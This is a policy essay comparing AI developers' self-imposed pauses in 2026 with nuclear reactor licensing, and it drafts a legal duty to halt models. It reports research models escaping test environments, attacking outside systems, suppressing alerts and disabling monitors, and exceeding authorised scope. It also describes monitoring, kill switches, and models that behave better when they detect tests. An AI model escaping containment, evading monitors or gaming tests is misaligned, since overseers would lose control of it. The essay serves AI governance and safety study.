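After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in its research data centres wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the remaining work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring.

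OpenAI announced the training pause only on 18 August, after it had ended, though its largest planned run was still on hold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training and tests had resumed by then. OpenAI meant to use them to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour before continuing with the large run. Starting small is sensible, and reactor operators likewise raise power in steps, but it meant that some training resumed before OpenAI had the evidence it wanted.

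### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

A second reason to slow down came from OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, though it always intended to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

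To its credit, OpenAI acted while the danger was still uncertain, whereas FirstEnergy and TEPCO had both treated uncertainty as a reason to carry on. But OpenAI did not halt all further development of Astra. Some training and tests already met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" waited until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The large training run had restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The post does not name the person or committee that approved the restart. It also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

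OpenAI did publish some of its evidence. In one test, it gave models very hard or impossible tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every attempt, OpenAI also had to rely on other filters and on monitoring. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

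### A thirty-minute rule

The monitoring system OpenAI built that summer includes AI's nearest equivalent to a reactor's completion time. Automatic detectors examine a model's internal activity as it runs, and more powerful automated systems investigate anything suspicious. If these systems find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to prove it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

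At Davis-Besse, the NRC thought it needed proof of a leak before it could enforce the rule against leaks. On paper, OpenAI's rule reverses that burden of proof by calling for a halt when there is doubt. It also lets staff act without asking head office, which the manager at Fukushima could not do openly. But OpenAI only "expects" staff to pause, and no outsider checks whether they do.

The rule applies to reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools and, since 7 August, to all tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A company with a fixed amount of hardware would therefore do about a sixth less of that work (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%). If OpenAI monitors most of its work, monitoring could reduce its output each year by more than a two-week pause did, since two weeks is about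 4% of a year.

In November OpenAI added a tool called Control Room that can stop research work within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. The tool is part of the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. It solves a practical problem that a legal duty cannot, because a duty to halt is of little use if staff have to search a data centre for the right program.

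### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and paused training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models. The pause covered much more than the run that went wrong, as it should when the same error might exist elsewhere. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

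During the pause, OpenAI had groups of its own agents test the barriers. The agents found previously unknown software faults and mistakes in the company's settings that would have let a model escape to the internet. OpenAI fixed these and found no route that an agent could easily use while hiding from the monitors. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

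The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs, and OpenAI did not have to wait until they had. By contrast, if a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its licensee needs the NRC's authorisation to restart it.

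Three days before the paused training restarted, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power.

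On the day OpenAI published that post, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This decision is better evidence of self-restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch even though the model had caused no known harm to outsiders, and it did not reschedule the launch for a few weeks later.

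### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It disclosed in its 31 August post on alignment and security that it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did both after weakening its general promise to pause, so a policy's wording may be a poor predictor of what a company does when it finds a specific fault.

The affected work was narrow, however, and Anthropic kept selling its models and continued other training. It also approved its own restarts, although its agreement with METR to investigate the incidents lets outsiders criticise the result.

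### What has changed since October

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company trains its models without live internet access. It was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

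According to the same post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and the board committee may oversee them. In a nuclear licence, the word would be "shall". A company needs some discretion over minor tests, but a restart after a serious incident is surely important enough to require a review.

California is meanwhile seeking a court order. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

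The suit relies on California's general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the changes include better monitoring and secure testing environments, and that Bonta also wants $2,500 for each violation.

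Bonta alleges that the attack was one of 80 known incidents and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though it might count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company than a fine of that size.

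OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested Bonta's claims. One of them matters for the October restart. He notes that OpenAI itself reported early that month that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the 30-minute rule gives no protection if the alert never arrives.

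The suit shows that a state can seek something like a shutdown order without an AI-specific law. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, whereas the NRC can make an order effective immediately. A judge would also have no staff of inspectors and would have to learn how OpenAI's systems work from experts hired by the two sides.

### Do developers stop themselves?

The developers' record on halting is fairly good. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work without an order from a regulator and before anyone had died. OpenAI also became faster at responding. It took a week after the July attack to realise that its agents were responsible, but in September it stopped training on the day the model got out. It repeatedly stopped more than the faulty run, and by its own account the new security work involved "great cost and delays" to research.

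The same events also support a less generous reading. Two of OpenAI's four halts, and Anthropic's as well, began only after models had escaped or attacked someone. Both companies kept their public services running, chose which research could continue, and decided when they had done enough. OpenAI announced two of its restarts only afterwards. Outsiders learned the conditions for restarting from the same companies that had to meet them and could change them.

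A partial halt is often right, because a developer that discovers a fault in a testing system has no reason to switch off a hospital's access to an unrelated model. A short pause does not prove carelessness if engineers can fix the fault in 11 days. A developer's power to change the conditions is a more serious weakness, because after a dangerous event, a company under pressure to resume may sincerely come to believe that a weaker safeguard is enough, and nobody outside can insist on the stronger one.

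The pauses are also weak evidence of how these companies would behave if stopping were much more expensive. EDF kept reactors off for months during an energy crisis. No large AI developer has yet had to withdraw its main product for that long, and the expense may be hardest to bear while competitors are still selling theirs.

### Competition as a reason not to halt

A nuclear operator that restarts a reactor after a year can sell its electricity at the market price, even if another power station supplied its customers in the meantime. An AI developer that stops for a year may return with an outdated model and few customers. A developer three months ahead of its closest competitor can pause for two weeks and keep most of its lead, but after a six-month pause it will be three months behind.

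OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for this pressure by stating that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI would again judge for itself whether it had met them.

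Anthropic's reason for its exception is that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster next year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If the careful developer pauses, this falls only to 5%. If the careless one then gains customers and money and hurries to extend its lead, its chance of causing a disaster might rise to 7%, making the total risk higher than it was without the pause.

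The argument is valid, but it depends on the pause raising the other developer's risk by more than about one percentage point. Nobody can currently measure that effect, and every developer is likely to believe it is the careful one.

In a volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a single organisation can remove the whole danger by halting. This fairly describes the case of one developer's model with a known fault. OpenAI's pause in September kept its models off the internet whatever its competitors were doing. Competition makes such a halt more expensive but no less effective. The argument for continuing is much stronger when the danger comes from the whole industry's progress, because one developer can reduce that danger only slightly by stopping.

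*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Coordination would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to stop, but an agreement between competitors to slow down could conflict with antitrust law.

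On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

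The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. The evaluators examine and report, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop. They may still make it harder for a company to restart on weak evidence, because it will know that outsiders have seen the evidence too.

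Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for a general slowdown. He implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). His position resembles prime responsibility in its simplest form, in which each company looks after its own product. This approach works if companies find the faults in time and bear the cost of fixing them. Amodei's proposal addresses the case where each developer believes its own model is safe enough, but all of them are moving too fast to check.

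## How could a halt duty on AI developers be written on the nuclear model?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026, but each company chose what would make it stop and when it could start again. A reactor licence sets the conditions for stopping beforehand, and after the most serious events the licensee needs the regulator's permission to restart. A law could put a similar duty on AI developers, and its drafters could take much of it from reactor licences, academic proposals and the companies' own rules.

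### What can the comparison with reactors support?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some study the invention of the atomic bomb, and others study deterrence between rival powers or international bodies like the IAEA. A newer group looks at domestic safety regulation, which would include a halt duty. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic that AI rules can build on established ones.

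Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. There is also no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI to civilian power stations, not weapons. This answers part of the criticism, since companies also run power stations for profit. But unlike an AI system, a power station is a large object in a known place, and its design doesn't change every few months.

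Hatz argues that even if AI and nuclear technology have little in common, comparing them can supply useful concepts, warn against policies that have already failed, and make people willing to discuss ambitious proposals. That is persuasive for those purposes, but a halt duty would copy a rule from one field to the other, and Hatz accepts that direct copying requires close similarity.

The nuclear comparison has to be checked separately for each part of a halt rule. A repair deadline requires only that somebody can tell when a safeguard has broken, which is as possible with software as with a pump. A safety limit, such as a maximum pressure, requires a measurable quantity and a known point at which it becomes dangerous, and AI mostly lacks both. The comparison therefore supports repair deadlines for AI much better than safety limits, and it doesn't show how long the deadlines should be or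 where the limits should be set.

### A draft of the duty

A law might put the duty as follows. The wording is invented, and it combines published proposals with conditions adapted from reactor licences.

1. The developer that controls a model's weights must halt the model when this law requires it, and cannot transfer this duty by contract.
2. The developer must register each model above a set size with the regulator before training it. It needs the regulator's approval to continue training or to run a model with specified dangerous abilities.
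3. The developer may train or run a registered model only within operating limits that the regulator has accepted.
4. If the developer does not meet a limit, it must take the stated action within the stated time or halt the model.
5. Whenever the model is running, a named member of staff must be on duty who can halt it without asking anyone.
6. After a serious event, the developer may restart the model only with the regulator's consent.
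7. Compute hosts, deployers and the regulator must act on the dangers they can see, whatever the developer does.

The first and last of these clauses, which give the developer prime responsibility and leave the others with their own duties, come from the IAEA's principle.

The second clause is a compromise between licensing and registration. Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse or withdraw permission, but developers have to wait for a decision on every new model. Registration is lighter and gives the regulator a record of which models exist, who is responsible for them and whom to call at night. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

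Registration is enough for a halt duty, because the law itself can set the obligation. The draft keeps prior approval for the models that could do the most harm. The draft's weak point is that the developer will usually be the first to test a model for dangerous abilities. Because a low score lets the developer avoid a long wait for approval, someone else would have to repeat the tests.

### Where would the limits come from?

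The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one source of limits. In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get such help from it. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about whether the danger is close.

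Companies can adopt a halt duty voluntarily, or regulators can enforce one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it examined already set conditions for halting development and deployment when protections are insufficient.

An if-then commitment determines which protections a model needs. A halt duty also has to cover what happens when one of those protections stops working during routine operation. In a reactor licence, the limiting conditions for operation cover this, and an AI developer could derive similar conditions from a safety case.

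Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example for an imaginary model:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Test results, outside testers' reports and expert opinion |
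| Scope | Public access through an account, with an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to staff |

The scope of the safety case matters most for a halt duty. The developer has argued that the model is safe while a monitor watches it, so the argument no longer covers the model if the monitor fails. Having a working monitor is therefore an operating limit. The example safety case also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

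An AI developer's limits would come from a safety analysis, much as a reactor's technical specifications do. Like a reactor licensee, the developer could not change an accepted limit on its own.

Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Hatz describes a related proposal by Wasil and colleagues, called affirmative safety, under which developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

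### Principles first or rules first?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) might object that a halt duty with deadlines is too specific too soon. In *From Principles to Rules*, they advise governments to begin with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and to add more specific rules later. They also want governments to monitor closely how developers follow the principles and to build up regulators' expertise urgently. If a regulator writes a rule before it understands the technology, the rule may soon be out of date, and companies may follow it mechanically without thinking about safety.

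However, they accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. One of the assumptions they list behind their advice is that many safety practices are still new. This was truer of 2024 than of late 2026, when OpenAI measures its response to an alert in minutes. The draft also lets the developer choose its safeguards, and is specific only about what must happen when one of them fails.

Buhl and colleagues compare the drawbacks of specific rules and safety cases. A regulator that writes specific rules must work out which practices are good enough, although developers know more about them. With safety cases, developers do that work, but each review is slow and depends on the reviewer's judgement. It therefore seems sensible to use a safety case to decide whether a model may run, and fixed deadlines once something has gone wrong, when there may be no time for a long argument.

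### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases for training is the closest a developer has come to writing a halt duty for itself. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissent report with any flaws they find in the argument and an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

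The leaders in charge of a run are directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in their performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The veto makes it easier to stop a run than to continue it, as with a reactor. Kierans and colleagues describe how, in Japan before the Fukushima accident, formal compliance hid what researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The dissent report is a remedy for this failing because a colleague whose job is to find the weak point can't easily overlook it.

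But everyone who can veto a run works for OpenAI, which can also change the procedure. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

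*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A law could require the same of every large developer, and require outside review of the most important cases.

### Who may stop the model, and who may restart it?

OpenAI's senior leaders can veto a run, but they may be asleep when something goes wrong. The draft is therefore modeled on the reactor control room, where the operator on duty can shut down the plant. An AI company would similarly have a duty officer with the authority and the technical means to halt the model. The company could not punish an officer who halted it in good faith but was wrong, because after a few such punishments other officers would learn to wait.

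The conditions for restarting would depend on what had happened. If a safeguard failed but the model did no harm, the developer could restart once it had found and fixed the cause, and would report the event to the regulator. If the model had broken into another organisation's systems, escaped from its test environment or disabled its own monitoring, the developer would need the regulator's consent to restart. The regulator would have to decide within a fixed period and give reasons, so that the developer did not lose months waiting for a reply, but silence would not count as consent.

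Compute hosts would need to know less about the model. A host would have to stop a model at the developer's verified request, and stay able to do so. It would also have to act alone if it saw a customer's machines attacking others and could not reach the developer. Hosts can do this better if they know who their customers are. Schuett and colleagues cite a proposal by Egan and Heim for "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks. The regulator would have to inspect, respond to reports, and order a halt when the developer should have halted but did not.

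### The monitor fails at 2 a.m.

Suppose a developer sells a model that maintains other companies' websites. The model can use the internet and log in to customers' systems. A separate program monitors the model's actions and alerts staff if the model does something it shouldn't. The safety case depends on this monitor, so the operating limits require the monitor to be working whenever the model can use its tools.

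The monitor sends a signal every minute to show that it is running. At 2 a.m. a faulty update crashes it, and the signal stops. These deadlines apply:

| Time | If the monitor is still not working | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | The duty officer starts the repair | Everything |
| 3 a.m. | The developer cuts the model's access to the internet and to customers' systems | Answer questions and draft code for people to check |
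| 8 a.m. | The developer has stopped the model | Nothing |

The developer has one hour to restore the monitor. If it can't, it must cut outside access, and it must stop the model by the end of the sixth hour if the monitor still isn't working. If it can't cut outside access, it must stop the model at once.

These times are illustrative and rest on no measured risk. A real deadline would need the sort of calculation that nuclear engineers use for repairs, with figures that nobody has yet published for such a model. Suppose that the model takes 100,000 actions an hour through its tools, that one in a million is seriously harmful, and that the monitor normally catches 90% of these in time. The expected number of additional harmful actions in an hour without the monitor is

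100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.09,

or about one for every 11 such failures. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, the same risk would build up in six minutes, and an hour would be far too long.

The calculation also shows why cutting access comes before stopping. If cutting access removes 95% of the danger, the five hours from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m. add about 0.02 harmful actions (5 × 0.09 × 0.05), a quarter of the first hour's total. Customers keep part of the service and have time to prepare for losing the rest.

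Suppose the engineers repair the monitor at 5 a.m. Before they restore access, they have to check what the model did between 2 and 3 a.m., when it could use its tools without being monitored. They need records that the model could not have changed, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storage that nobody can overwrite. If the records show nothing wrong, the developer can restore access and report the failure. If they show a break-in, or if the records for that hour are missing, the developer has to stop the model and needs the regulator's consent to restart it.

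A developer could abuse the one-hour deadline. If the monitor failed ten times in a month for 55 minutes each, the developer could run the model unmonitored for more than nine hours without missing a deadline. The rule would therefore also need a monthly limit on unmonitored time. Planned maintenance should not count as a failure, because the developer can cut outside access before it begins.

### How OpenAI's September incident compares

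NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitor detected one of the company's research models reaching an outside chatbot in September 2026, and that a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which OpenAI said caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier under OpenAI's own 30-minute rule.

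The guidelines that OpenAI published a week later might not have stopped the run sooner. Under them, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and in this case somebody had. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has read it, so a better rule would stop the run unless a named person decides, with reasons, that it can continue.

Control Room, the off switch that OpenAI added in November, has since fixed part of the problem. The software that generates a model's output now checks with Control Room whether each research job may continue. If Control Room fails, research models stop, much as control rods drop when a reactor loses power to the magnets holding them. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and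 OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

A reactor needs many hours to cool down, so the deadlines in its licence partly reflect physics. A model can stop in under a minute, so the six hours in the worked example are entirely for the engineers and the customers. A regulator could shorten them whenever the customers had little to lose.

### Nobody has measured the failure rates

A reactor's pressure limit is based on known properties of steel and water, but limits for AI have no such basis. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) studied mainly the first version of Anthropic's policy and criticised the lack of rigorous justification for numerical thresholds. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has basic limitations as a measure of safety. Kasirzadeh also warns that several models together,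 or a long chain of indirect causes, might produce a catastrophe that would be hard to predict from tests of one model.

The limit in the safety-case example is a chance of 1 in 10 million a year. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this limit, a developer would need about 30 million years of accident-free operation (3 ÷ 0.0000001), added up over all similar systems. The nuclear industry doesn't have that much experience either, but it can calculate small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI developers have no such rates.

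This objection defeats a rule that requires a halt when the chance of disaster passes an exact figure. It has less force against a rule that sets minimum standards for safeguards. An inspector can check whether the monitor was running, how long staff took to answer an alert, and whether the off switch worked at the last drill. A developer can also plant harmless imitations of forbidden actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 180 out of 200, the first estimate of its detection rate is 90%, though real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the imitations.

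A developer could have a working monitor, meet every operating limit and still cause a disaster that nobody had imagined, so it needs a general duty to halt when it faces an obvious danger that the limits do not cover.

### Models may behave better when tested

Unlike a pump, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the results worthless as evidence for a safety case. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and never when it detects a test. If it detects 99% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.01% of them and look a hundred times safer than it is.

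Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which a run cannot go ahead. The automated systems that grade a model during training should also not see its step-by-step reasoning, since the model might otherwise learn to hide bad intentions from its monitors.

These precautions may not be enough for more capable models. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case for a weak model can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer has to show that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

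A model might deceive its developer, which is a reason to base a halt duty on what happens in operation as well as on test results, and to put the monitor, the records and the off switch where the model cannot interfere with them. If a model can interfere with all three, its developer has no good evidence that the limits are being met, and should halt it.

### Some users cannot do without the model

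Suddenly halting a model could leave a hospital without its appointment system or a bank without its fraud checks. As more organisations depend on the model, a halt becomes more harmful and the developer gains a credible excuse for avoiding one.

Stopping in stages helps, as in the worked example. The developer could also move customers to an older model that it has already shown to be safe. Deployers in essential services would have a duty to keep a fallback and practise using it, and a hospital without one should not connect the model to anything vital. Raj reports that OpenAI already separates research, which Control Room covers, from its public services, which have other systems for taking a model down.

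An immediate halt will still endanger someone's life in some cases. The halt duty could include an exception based on the American emergency rule for reactors. The duty officer could keep a limited service running to protect the people at risk, but not to avoid lost sales or angry customers. The officer would have to record the reason at the time and tell the regulator at once.

### Can a regulator check the developer's work?

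A new AI regulator would know less about a model than the people who trained it. Buhl and colleagues say that relying on safety cases could make this worse, because a regulator that never has to specify good practice may develop less expertise and depend on the industry to explain what is safe.

Safety cases spread in other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s convinced people that following design rules was not enough. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but little empirical evidence supports this, and critics argue that they can give a false sense of assurance. Outsiders may also find a long technical document hard to check, especially if the company keeps parts of it secret.

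The regulator can enforce the simpler parts of a halt duty without matching the developer's knowledge of machine learning. An inspector can arrive unannounced, ask the duty officer to stop a test job, and time how long it takes. For harder questions, the regulator can use independent evaluators. Some researchers in Hatz's review suggest private auditors could check security and management under public supervision, while a public body tests the most dangerous abilities itself.

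The burden of proof also helps here, because an inspector who cannot follow the argument that a model is safe doesn't have to refute it. The developer has to explain it better or wait. But a regulator that makes developers wait too often because it has too few competent staff will soon lose political support, so Schuett and colleagues are right to call building expertise urgent.

### Will everyone else relax?

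If the law gives the developer prime responsibility, a compute host may stop checking for problems and a deployer may assume that someone else is watching. The draft tries to prevent this by giving the host and the deployer each a duty they can carry out alone and a penalty that does not depend on the developer's. A deployer that sees the model deleting customers' files has to disconnect the model, even if the developer is about to halt it for everyone. The host has to answer a stop request at any hour.

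Drills would show whether these duties worked in practice. Once a year, a developer could ask its host to stop a test copy without using the developer's own controls. If the host took two days to find the right machines, the regulator would learn of the delay before an emergency. The residual duties are still the part of the draft that people are most likely to neglect, because a host that never has to use its off switch gets no visible benefit from maintaining it.

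### Will licences protect the largest companies?

Suppose that preparing a safety case, staffing a duty desk and paying evaluators cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A rule that the largest developers can easily afford may keep new ones out, which would give the largest developers a commercial reason to support it when they are asked to comment.

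Buhl and colleagues think the cost of safety cases is tolerable for now, because only a handful of wealthy companies build the most advanced models, but they are unsure whether this will last. Templates and shared standards could lower the cost. The law could also exempt models that can do little harm, so that a small company would pay the full cost only if it built something dangerous.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could spread good practice, as INPO does among nuclear operators. But if it also decided which models could run or restart, three established companies would have power over their future competitors. A public regulator should make that decision and treat the body's standards as advice.

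A small company with a dangerous model would have to meet the same operating limits as a large one. This would sometimes keep a good product off the market, but exempting small companies would let those with the least money for safeguards run dangerous models without them. Nuclear regulators do not let a small electricity company run a reactor without the safeguards it cannot afford.
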